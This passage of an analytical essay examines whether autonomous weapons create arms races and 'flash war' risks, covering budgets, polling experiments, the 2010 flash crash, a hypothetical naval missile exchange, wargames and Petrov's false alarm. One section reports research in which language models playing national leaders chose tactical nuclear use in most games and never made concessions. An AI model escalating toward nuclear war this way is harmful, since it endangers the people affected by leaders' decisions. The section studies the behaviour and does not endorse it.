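The Chinese figure comes from a review of 2020 public procurement records by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The records left out classified contracts, so the real total was higher, and it has probably grown since. Vladimir Putin announced the Russian target in September 2024 and said it was ten times the previous year's output. Most of those drones had pilots or flew to preset coordinates.

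The Turkish and Israeli figures measure exports. Companies have a reason to make drones for export even if no rival threatens their own country, so these figures are weak evidence of an arms race.

### Applying Wallace's test again

Wallace's test applies to total military spending, so growth in the American autonomy budget does not satisfy it, however fast. Spending on any new technology can grow quickly at first, because doubling a small sum is easy.

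The Pentagon's total request rose by 13.4% in fiscal 2026, or about 10% after inflation, which is at Wallace's threshold. The 2027 defence request is about 42% higher than the previous year's budget. If Congress approved it in full, the increase would be the largest since the Korean War, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. But $350 billion of the request depends on budget reconciliation. Without that money, the increase would be about 9% before inflation, which is below the threshold.

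China's military spending also grows too slowly for an arms race, at around 7% a year, though this is faster than Wallace's normal rate. Official Chinese figures leave out some military spending, but the growth rate is wrong only if the omitted part is growing much faster than the rest. An arms race requires both countries to pass the test at the same time, so by this test the United States and China are not in one.

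Russia and its European neighbours may well be in an arms race in Wallace's sense. In 2024, Russian military spending rose by 38%, German by 28% and Polish by 31%, and each side is clearly reacting to the other. But that race is mainly about ammunition, tanks, air defence and soldiers' pay. Israel's spending grew even faster because of the wars in Gaza and Lebanon, while spending by Iran, its main rival, fell by about 10%.

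A critic could object that spending is the wrong measure for weapons this cheap. Owen West, who advises the Pentagon on its Drone Dominance programme, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States had been paying $30,000 to $40,000 for a small drone that costs its adversaries about $500 (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). At those prices, a million drones cost an adversary $500 million and the United States about $35 billion. A country could arm itself with millions of drones and barely change its total spending, so Wallace's test would not detect the buildup.

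A country can also pay for drones by buying fewer traditional weapons. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in June that the Pentagon would do this if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Wallace would see this as ordinary modernisation rather than an arms race, but a rival that had to face the drones might feel just as threatened.

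Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) disagree with Scharre more directly in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They argue that "arms race dynamics are already observable" in military AI and that smaller wars speed them up by showing which weapons work and spreading knowledge of how to use them. They cite exchanges of such knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is good evidence of an arms race in the looser sense, but it does not meet Wallace's definition. A state that buys a weapon because it worked in someone else's war is also not necessarily responding to a rival.

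Some weapons are plainly in an arms race in the biologists' sense. Anti-ship missiles and ships' defences have been changing in response to each other for decades, and Russia's jet drones and Ukraine's interceptors are also changing in response to each other. But these are competitions in speed and accuracy. Whether states are also handing decisions to machines because their rivals have done so is a separate question, which can't be answered from budgets.

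### The reasons officials give

Several official statements cite a rival as a reason for a programme, but none of those below says that a country gave up human approval because a rival had.

When the Pentagon launched its Replicator drone programme in 2023, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks said it would help to overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. The programme was a response to the size of China's forces rather than to its autonomous weapons. The officials who presented the 2026 budget also named China as the main reason for it, but they did not mention a Chinese counterpart when presenting the new section on autonomy.

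A year later, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Ukraine is a partner of the United States, so this is imitation rather than rivalry, although American planners presumably expect to face similar drones.

Major General Steven Marks, who directs the DAWG, came closest to describing a response to a rival's autonomy. He told the Senate hearing on March 5, 2026 that adversaries understood the importance of autonomous systems, and gave Russia's Rubicon drone unit as his example. He was impressed by how Russia had organised the unit outside its normal command structure to hunt valuable targets. Rubicon is best known for drones with human pilots, so its success is a reason to copy its organisation but not to remove people from decisions.

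The United States has also copied an enemy's weapon. A few days before the hearing, American forces attacked Iran with the LUCAS, a drone reverse-engineered from Iran's own Shahed-136. This is a very clear case of reciprocal arming, but the basic Shahed flies to coordinates that a person has chosen, so the United States was matching its price and range rather than any ability to select targets.

In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of provoking competition and warned of a growing technological gap. Reuters reported in July 2025 that India had planned drone subsidies after fighting Pakistan that May, partly to counter a Pakistani drone programme that had help from China and Turkey. China and India were both reacting to rivals, but neither was clearly reacting to a rival's decision to let machines choose targets.

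American officials tend to give more practical reasons for wanting autonomy in particular. Travis Metz, who manages Drone Dominance, told the senators that the next round of its competition would require drones that reduce the burden on pilots and cope with electronic warfare. Similar motives, jamming and a shortage of pilots, best explained the autonomy in Ukraine's attack drones. Metz also said that operators would be "on the loop" all the time. Strictly, that means they could veto a drone's actions but would not have to approve them, though he may have been using the phrase loosely.

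Domestic industry is another motive. One of the programme's two goals is to build up American suppliers, because Chinese companies have more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones. At the hearing, Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire asked for help for a company in her state that she described as the only American maker of drone motors. Her point about supply was reasonable, but Wallace's definition excludes growth that comes from such domestic pressures.

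The Senate's draft defence bill would also permit a separate military command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary. Such a command would have its own reasons to ask for more money every year, regardless of what China did.

### Public support when rivals have the weapons

Even if officials rarely cite a rival's autonomous weapons, voters might care about them. Most people dislike the idea of such weapons when simply asked about it in a poll. In a 2020 Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, 75% of those with a firm opinion were opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Opposition was among the strongest in Turkey, at 73%, but Turkey has still become one of the world's leading drone makers.

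Michael Horowitz tested whether this opposition depends on the circumstances. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked some Americans a plain question about autonomous weapons. Others first read information that might change their minds, such as that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them. Most people who were asked the plain question opposed the weapons, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter had found in 2013, but support rose when people read that the weapons were needed. In a later lecture, Horowitz said that moral qualms went away once people heard that America's adversaries already had the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

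Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz had asked people to assume things that favoured the weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he needed arguments that might weaken opposition to the weapons to test how firm it was. He agreed that support would probably fall if people read that the weapons worked badly. His participants were also a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, not a representative cross-section of the country.

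*AI on the Battlefield?* reports a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans that supports his main finding. People became more favourable to lethal AI weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. Fear can explain the effect of rivals' weapons but not easily that of allies' weapons, which are not a threat. People may find a weapon more acceptable once other countries have it.

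Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend more on who has the weapon than on who the enemy is. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the type of opponent made no significant difference to support, which was highest in China.

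These experiments fit the fourth premise, but they measure what people say about a hypothetical weapon just after reading a sentence or two about it, whereas in a real debate people would also hear opposing arguments. The results suggest that public opinion would do little to restrain a government that wanted to match a rival, but not that voters would demand that it do so.

### How talk of a race can cause one

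Governments act on what they believe about their rivals, so saying there is an arms race can help start one. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state should keep human approval only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If a minister's speech about a race lowers that estimate from 75% to 60%, automating becomes the better choice, even though the rival has done nothing new.

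The United States had a similar experience in the late 1950s, when politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though fear of the gap was not the only reason.

Scharre advises governments to avoid claims of an AI arms race, partly because such claims may encourage others to cut corners on testing. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. The programme had planned 103 tests of a dangerous condition in which a rotor loses lift in its own downwash, but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, an Osprey entered that condition and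 crashed, killing 19.

The Osprey example shows that armed forces take such shortcuts, but not that rivalry causes them. The programme manager said that "meeting a funding deadline" had mattered more than completing the tests, and no foreign country was racing to build a tiltrotor aircraft. If a budget deadline can do this much damage, a belief that China is about to pull ahead could do more, but that is an inference.

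The way American officials now talk about risk would worry Scharre. West, citing Hegseth, told the Senate hearing that "our major risk here is risk aversion". In the programme's first competition, 25 companies brought their drones to Fort Benning in Georgia, where about 100 service members flew them for two weeks. The Pentagon then planned to order 30,000 drones within days. That is fast, but the soldiers who would use the drones tested them first, and a piloted drone that fails usually costs its owner a few thousand dollars.

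Two weeks of testing would be much too short for software that chooses its own targets, because the dangerous failures are rare and a short trial will probably miss them. If a drone attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 flights, a trial of 100 flights has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If 30,000 drones in service each flew once, there would be about 30 wrongful attacks. Testers would need roughly 3,000 flights without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000, and that result would apply only in conditions like those of the test.

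A rival's progress is also a reason to test weapons properly, because an army that fields unreliable weapons first may lose to one that fields reliable ones a year later. Scharre therefore suggests that governments invest visibly in testing, both to improve their weapons and to show rivals that they are not rushing to field them.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace developed his test to find out whether arms races make war more likely. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4%).

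Much of the link Wallace found between arms races and war came from how he counted. He treated each pair of opposing countries as a separate case, so most of the wars in his data were parts of the two world wars. Paul Diehl counted again in "Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look" (1983) and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that ten of the 13 wars happened without a mutual build-up. Later work by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl suggests that arms races do raise the risk of war, but mainly between countries that have been rivals for a long time.

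Even a strong correlation would not show that the weapons caused the wars, because countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 after a naval race, but by 1912 Germany had largely given up trying to catch the Royal Navy and was spending more on its army. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never fought each other directly.

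These studies measure whether growing arsenals make leaders more likely to choose war, whereas Scharre fears that fast enough weapons could start or widen a war that no leader had chosen. None of the studies covers a competition in reaction speed.

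## The risk that automated forces escalate a crisis by reacting to each other

People who argue that automation leaves both sides worse off usually cite the risk of a flash war, in which automated forces react to each other too fast for leaders to intervene. Nobody has ever fought a flash war, so the evidence comes from a stock market crash, wargames, and false alarms that people had time to question.

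### The crash of May 6, 2010

The best-known of the stock market crashes that Scharre wrote about in Foreign Policy happened on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The main American share indices, which had already fallen about 4% that day, dropped another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash started with E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened |
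|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, absorb the first sales |
| 2:41–2:44 | Their programs sell what they have bought, and the price falls faster |
| 2:44–2:45 | The programs trade largely with each other, because few other buyers are left |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
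| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling, by now in a rising market |

The fund's program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth until the minute's volume reached 100,000, the program would sell 9,000, even though nobody new wanted to buy. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Longer-term investors, including the fund, had sold a net 80,000 contracts and bought only 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

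The CME's five-second pause stopped every program in that market at once. Traders could still submit new orders during the pause, and the exchange could match these with the sell orders already waiting, according to FIA, a futures industry trade association. The market-wide circuit breakers were never triggered, according to the regulators' findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*, although Altmann and Sauer (2017) credit "circuit breakers" set up by the authorities in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*.

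Many firms also paused their own systems. With so many buyers gone, some shares in large companies traded for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators then required all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes.

Investigators disagree about what started the crash. The regulators blamed the fund's program, but Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some in the industry were unconvinced. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and "spoofing" the next year, but economists still dispute how much his orders mattered. For the comparison with war, the trigger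 matters less than how the programs' reactions worsened the fall.

Automated systems can escalate by reacting to each other even when they react slowly. Altmann and Sauer mention two booksellers whose pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price slightly below its rival's, and the other charged about 1.27 times its rival's price, so both prices rose by roughly 27% each round. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. The pricing rules caused the rise, but it took weeks, so a person could have stopped it at any time. A faster loop could do its damage before anyone was able to step in.

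### Two patrols and one false detection

Suppose two rival naval patrols, A and B, are 15 km apart during a crisis. Each has eight anti-ship missiles that fly at 300 metres per second, so a missile takes 50 seconds to arrive. Each also has automatic guns that shoot at incoming missiles. Both navies have also programmed their computers to return fire by launching two missiles for every one they detect, which takes 10 seconds.

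A's sensors mistake sunlight flashing off the sea for a missile launch. Ten seconds later, A fires two missiles at B. B's sensors correctly detect them, and after another ten seconds B fires four. Under its rule, A should now fire eight, but it has only six left and fires those. B then fires its last four. All 16 missiles are in the air 40 seconds after the flash, 20 seconds before the first two are due to arrive.

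Under its return-fire rule, A launched two missiles in response to one that did not exist, which turned the error into an exchange of fire. Everything after that worked as the designers intended, but the result would have been different under other rules.

| Automatic rules on both sides | Result of A's false detection |
|---|---|
| Shoot at incoming missiles only | A's guns may fire at nothing, and B has no missile to shoot at |
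| Also return fire on detecting a missile | 16 missiles in 40 seconds |
| Also return fire, but only after a hit | Nothing hits A, so A doesn't fire back |
| Also fire first if the enemy seems about to attack | B may mistake A's gunfire for the start of an attack |

The first row describes a gun like Phalanx, which cannot hit a patrol 15 km away. If it fires by mistake, a similar gun on the other side has nothing to react to. A system that shoots only at incoming missiles therefore cannot start the chain alone. It could still contribute, for example if it mistook an aircraft for a missile and shot it down, and the other side then attacked because a rule required it or a commander ordered it.

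Firing back one missile instead of two would slow the exchange but not end it. The same 16 missiles would take 160 seconds to launch, which might give an officer time to intervene.

Interception is also more urgent than return fire. A ship has to intercept a missile within seconds or be hit, but if it survives, it can usually return fire a minute or an hour later. A navy could therefore automate interception and keep human approval for return fire without making its ships much easier to sink. The exception is a ship that expects to lose its own missiles when it is hit.

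The example also shows how both sides could end up worse off. If patrols meet 1,000 times a year and each side's sensors report a false launch once in 10,000 meetings, a return-fire rule on one side would cause an unprovoked attack about once in ten years. If both sides have the rule, such attacks would happen about once in five years, and the victim would fire back automatically. The rule also lets each side reply faster to a real attack, so it does more harm than good only if real attacks are rare enough, as they are between countries at peace.

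### Altmann and Sauer on strategic stability

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, give the best-developed version of the flash war argument. They distinguish two kinds of stability. Arms race stability depends on whether one side's new weapons lead the other to deploy more. Crisis stability depends on whether the weapons tempt a government to attack before it has had time to collect reliable information and consider its options.

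They expect autonomous weapons to damage the first kind because the weapons would spread easily. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large state programme, whereas autonomy mostly requires software, which people can copy or steal.

Altmann and Sauer's main concern about crises is that opposing swarms may be deployed close together. The control software would have to react to signs of an attack in a split second, by evading or counter-attacking before the enemy destroyed the swarm. A glint of sunlight, a sudden movement or a malfunction could look like such a sign. Altmann and Sauer add that armed forces could not test these encounters beforehand. A navy can run its own software through millions of simulated battles, but it can't test how that software would interact with its rival's, because it doesn't have the rival's software.

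A swarm that only evades would not start an exchange of fire. The danger comes from permission to counter-attack, as with the patrols.

Altmann and Sauer also think swarms would encourage deliberate attacks. A government might want to strike first because swarms put no pilots at risk, could be cheap, and can approach from so many directions that they are difficult to defend against. Swarms might also threaten nuclear submarines or the antennas that transmit launch orders. Even if such an attack would probably fail, the possibility could make nuclear powers more nervous.

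Some who warn that automated forces could escalate a crisis by reacting to each other concede that this would not happen if only one side had autonomous weapons. Their examples of runaway algorithms come from shops and stock exchanges rather than weapons. Their examples of people preventing disaster are Cold War false alarms, in all of which "human reasoning led to restraint". If people had reacted differently in even one of those cases, there might be no one alive to record it, so the record probably makes human judgement look more reliable than it is.

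### Wargames with human players

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. People played the governments in a future East Asian crisis that set China against the United States and its allies. The players had both autonomous systems and crewed forces, and could choose how much autonomy to allow.

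In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. Crewed forces seemed better at deterring an opponent, perhaps because putting lives at risk shows commitment, although replacing them with uncrewed forces did not necessarily signal a weaker commitment. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

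This was one exploratory game, and people decided how its fictional machines would behave. It shows that experts find accidental escalation plausible, but it cannot measure how likely such escalation is. The finding about signals may be more useful because it concerns the human players' own choices.

Horowitz points out that when a government puts its weapons in automatic mode to show resolve, its rival may not believe it has done so. His example, summarised by the Lowy Institute, is an alternative version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in which the American ships blockading Cuba carried weapons programmed to fire at any Soviet ship that crossed the line. If the Soviet leaders had believed this, they would have known that crossing meant a fight, and might have turned back. But Washington would have had to convince them that the weapons really were in automatic mode, and they might have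 suspected a bluff. Switching to automatic mode therefore creates a risk of an accident even if the rival doesn't believe the signal.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in between 64% and 86% of its games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

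Payne's simulation included accidents much like the false detection at sea. The software sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was a mistake. At least one such accident occurred in 86% of the games. Two of them turned an action planned by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war. Gemini was the only model that chose full nuclear war deliberately.

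Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was a final turn after which the game would end. It did not shorten the time to think, so the result shows how a player behaves when it is running out of chances to win and does not support fears about speed.

A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8–22%. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs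 and a non-nuclear one in others.

Payne's models played a long game against an opponent, while those in the larger test each answered a single question, so the two results don't contradict each other. The players' goals may also matter. In the border crisis game in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players kept finding ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell what caused the difference. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list.

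Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models had to decide what a fictional country should do after nine rounds of escalation that were the same in every version. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These simulations show little about the software that controls weapons. A ship's automated gun compares an object's speed and course with fixed limits and produces the same result whenever it receives the same data, whereas a language model playing a president writes about credibility and may choose differently the next time. The simulations are more relevant to staff work, where a model might draft a leader's options during a crisis. If the model keeps suggesting nuclear threats, the leader may make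 a bad decision even with plenty of time.

### Fast decisions and slow weapons

The main objection to the idea of a flash war is that weapons are much slower than decisions, and faster software does little to shorten the time needed to prepare and move forces. A trading program can sell a billion dollars' worth of shares almost instantly to a buyer on another continent, but a warship travelling at 55 km/h needs 18 hours to cover 1,000 km. A bomber flying at the speed of an airliner needs over an hour, plus the time to load weapons and brief the crew, and an army may need weeks to assemble an invasion force.

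An automated battle also stops when the weapons run out. The two patrols fired everything they had in 40 seconds and then could not continue, because warships usually have to return to port to reload their large missiles. Such a flash battle might kill hundreds of people, but leaders would then have hours or days to talk to each other. Governments would have to give new orders to turn the battle into a war, and they could decide not to.

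Past incidents lend this objection considerable support. After Iraq's attack on the USS Stark, the United States accepted that it was a mistake and did not retaliate. According to CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, calling it a hazard to shipping. The United States called the seizure unlawful, and China returned the drone within days. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared air strikes in response but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An automatic return-fire rule would have triggered a response without anyone making that comparison.

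But leaders don't always use the time well. On August 4, 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never happened. The commander on the scene soon warned that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, but President Johnson ordered air strikes that same day. Three days later, Congress passed the resolution that Johnson used to expand the war. People made every decision, and hours passed between the false detection and the order to strike.

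Automation could put leaders in a similar position more often. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account of a Hoover Institution wargame, an AI-enabled Chinese system malfunctions and fires on an American ship. American politicians demand retaliation, and the United States begins joint patrols with Taiwan's navy. The malfunction was scripted, so the game isn't evidence of how often such malfunctions would happen, but it illustrates how a machine's mistake could lead to war over several days even if people were in charge throughout.

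### Where leaders would not have hours

Some opposing forces are already within range of each other, so a large exchange could begin without either side moving anything first. Greater Seoul begins a few dozen kilometres from the North Korean border, and artillery shells could reach parts of it within a couple of minutes. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second would cross it there in about seven minutes. If both sides had automatic return fire along the whole front, the first few minutes could do enough damage to make peace very difficult to restore.

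Networks can spread an error across a fleet. If one patrol's false detection appears on every ship's screens, patrols hundreds of kilometres away may treat it as an attack on them all. Requiring each patrol to confirm an attack with its own sensors would contain the mistake, but it would also slow the response to a real attack.

Cyberattacks and jamming reach their targets almost instantly, and they are also areas in which Robert Work was willing to let machines act without human approval. An automated response that disabled a communications network might seem minor, but if the network also carried missile warnings, its owner could conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. Physical attacks on warning radars could have the same effect. The country's leaders might then have only minutes to decide how to respond, even though none of the weapons that could destroy their country had been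 launched.

Fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if no machine fired. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at RAND, warned in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) that people who expect to lose if they hesitate may get "itchier trigger fingers". Slow weapons would then offer little protection, because leaders would not believe they had time to wait.

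These exceptions weaken the objection but don't refute it. An accidental exchange of fire between two isolated patrols would probably stay local unless leaders chose to escalate. Along a crowded front, or in systems that support nuclear forces, automated reactions could do serious harm before anyone could stop them.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to tell the leadership whether the warning was real. He reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

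Petrov could not inspect the system's workings, but he knew things it did not take into account. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and he had no confirmation from ground radar.

A hypothetical example shows how much such knowledge can matter. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and that the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and never missed a real attack. An alarm would then have about a 1% chance of being real. If half of all false alarms showed five missiles or fewer, but only one in 100 real attacks did, an alarm showing so few missiles would have about a 0.02% chance of being real.

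Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. A programmer could have told the computer to ignore attacks by five missiles, but would have had to think of that case in advance, while Petrov could think of it when it happened.

The pause was useful because he had something to check the warning against, which a sailor with three seconds and a single radar screen does not have. But the officers on patrol A could have checked simply by waiting a minute before returning fire. A missile launched from 15 km away takes 50 seconds to arrive, so by then they would have noticed that nothing had hit them and that their guns had found nothing to shoot down.

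## Ways to keep humans deciding without falling behind

Defenders can respond to faster attacks without automating the decision to fire. A navy whose captains have 9.5 seconds to approve a shot can let the gun decide, but it can also detect the missile sooner or build ships that survive a hit. If it can afford either, the missile's speed does not force it to automate, and automation is just the cheaper option. Two rivals can also agree to give up the weapons that leave them the least time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987.

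### Measures a state can take alone

The table uses the earlier example of a ship whose radar first detects a missile at 27.6 km. The missile flies at 900 metres per second. The distances in the first column are assumptions.

| Measure | Term of the formula it changes | Decision window |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.5 s |
| Earlier detection, at 60 km | Detection distance | 45 s |
| Earlier detection plus an outer layer that intercepts at 15 km | Detection distance, last useful intercept and interceptor flight time | 23 s for the first shot |
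| Hardening, so that an intercept at 2 km is still useful | Last useful intercept and interceptor flight time | 16 s |
| Decoys | None, but fewer missiles hit | 9.5 s |
| Dispersal | None, but each hit does less harm | 9.5 s |
| Forces that can answer later | None, but return fire can wait | 9.5 s |

Earlier detection helps most, and still helps when missiles get faster. In the original example, a missile at 1,450 metres per second left no time for a decision, but it leaves 22 seconds if the ship detects it at 60 km. At sea, detection at that range usually requires an aircraft with a radar, and keeping one in the air around the clock takes several aircraft and crews. The US Army tried putting radar on tethered balloons over land. In October 2015 one broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, trailing a cable that cut off power to thousands of homes, and the Army later dropped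 the programme.

Ukraine found a cheaper way to get early warning of drones, using a network of roughly 10,000 microphones. At around $500 each, they cost about as much in total as one or two Patriot interceptors. A jet drone that passes a microphone 100 km from Kyiv at 600 km/h is still ten minutes from the city. But a state can put microphones only on ground it controls, and they give no useful warning of a ballistic missile, which arrives faster than its own sound.

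Layered defences let a navy keep human approval for most shots. If 20 missiles approach and an outer layer that needs approval stops 16, an automatic gun faces only four. The outer layer is expensive, because a long-range interceptor can cost $2 million or more, while a burst from a gun costs a few thousand dollars. Layers also depend on early detection. If the ship first detects a missile at 27.6 km, an interceptor cannot reach it by the time it is 15 km away, even with no delay for human approval.

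Decoys make it less disastrous for the captain to run out of time, though they don't give the captain any more of it. They are also well suited to automation, since a decoy launched by mistake usually wastes only the decoy. (The Missouri's chaff was an exception in 1991, when it drew fire from the Jarrett's gun.) On land, decoys can be very cheap. In 2022, Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers reportedly drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles. But a decoy that imitates a radar echo may not fool a missile that carries a camera, so navies have to keep replacing their decoys with new types.

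Hardening works best for things that stay in one place. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to destroy bombers parked in the open. Concrete shelters would have protected many aircraft from explosives that small, and a shelter costs much less than the aircraft inside it. A warship cannot carry that much concrete, and its radar antennas have to stay outside the armour. Good firefighting can partly make up for this. The Stark stayed afloat after its two hits because the crew controlled the fires and flooding.

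A navy can reduce the harm from each missile hit by spreading out its people and equipment. In the earlier example of ten approaching missiles, automatic mode prevented three hits but added an expected 100 units of harm from mistaken shootdowns. If dispersal cuts the harm per hit from 100 units to 30, automatic mode prevents only 90 units of harm, less than it adds. The captain should then keep human approval even while the missiles are on their way. But a dispersed force needs more crews, more fuel and more radio traffic, and each small group has fewer guns to protect it.

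If a force can survive an attack and retaliate later, nobody has to decide on retaliation while the attack is under way, though the force doesn't stop any incoming missiles. Britain has kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea since 1969, and each prime minister writes sealed instructions for its captain in case an attack destroys the government. New American submarines of this kind cost roughly $10 billion each. The arrangement would fail if an enemy learned to track the submarines, which is one reason Altmann and Sauer worry about underwater swarms.

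These methods don't help a tank crew when someone fires a rocket from 100 metres away, because the speed of the attack forces the crew to automate their defence. At sea, a navy with radar aircraft and long-range interceptors can keep a person in charge of most shots, but a poorer navy facing the same missile may not be able to afford any alternative to automation.

### Limits on automatic fire

A navy that does automate can still limit what the machine may do. The ICRC wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, as well as supervision by someone who can switch the weapon off. A UN expert group that includes the major military powers had already said in 2023 that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

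An autonomous weapon's chances of meeting something unexpected grow with the area it covers multiplied by the time it operates. A gun with a range of 2 km that spends half an hour in automatic mode covers about 6 square-kilometre-hours. A swarm that searches 2,500 square kilometres for three hours covers 7,500. If ambulances and farm lorries were equally common in both places, the swarm would have roughly 1,200 times as many chances to meet one that its designers had not thought of.

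The weapon can also return to human control by itself. A crew that switches to automatic mode for a half-hour attack but leaves it on for 24 hours lets the gun fire without approval for 48 times as long as necessary. A timer would prevent this but might run out during the attack. A better rule would restore human approval once the radar had gone ten minutes without tracking a threat. For return fire, which is less urgent, a navy could program in a pause like the one that halted E-mini trading in 2010.

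Enemies can exploit limits they know about. If a gun fires by itself only at objects faster than 250 metres per second, an attacker can send missiles at 240. The crew would then have nearly 80 seconds, which is enough to approve the shots unless there are very many missiles. A limit based on speed therefore fails fairly safely, unlike a limit on area, where an enemy can wait just outside for as long as it likes.

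### How the INF Treaty lengthened warning times

In late 1983, the United States began deploying the Pershing II, a nuclear ballistic missile, in West Germany. It did so in response to the Soviet SS-20, which could reach all of Western Europe. A Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in under ten minutes, whereas a missile from the United States took about half an hour. Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II would destroy their command posts before they could react, though the United States said Moscow was out of range.

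If it took six minutes to detect and confirm an attack and pass on orders, Soviet leaders would have had about two minutes to decide after a Pershing II launch, and about 24 after a missile launch from the United States. No procedure or computer could have made up that 22-minute difference in flight time.

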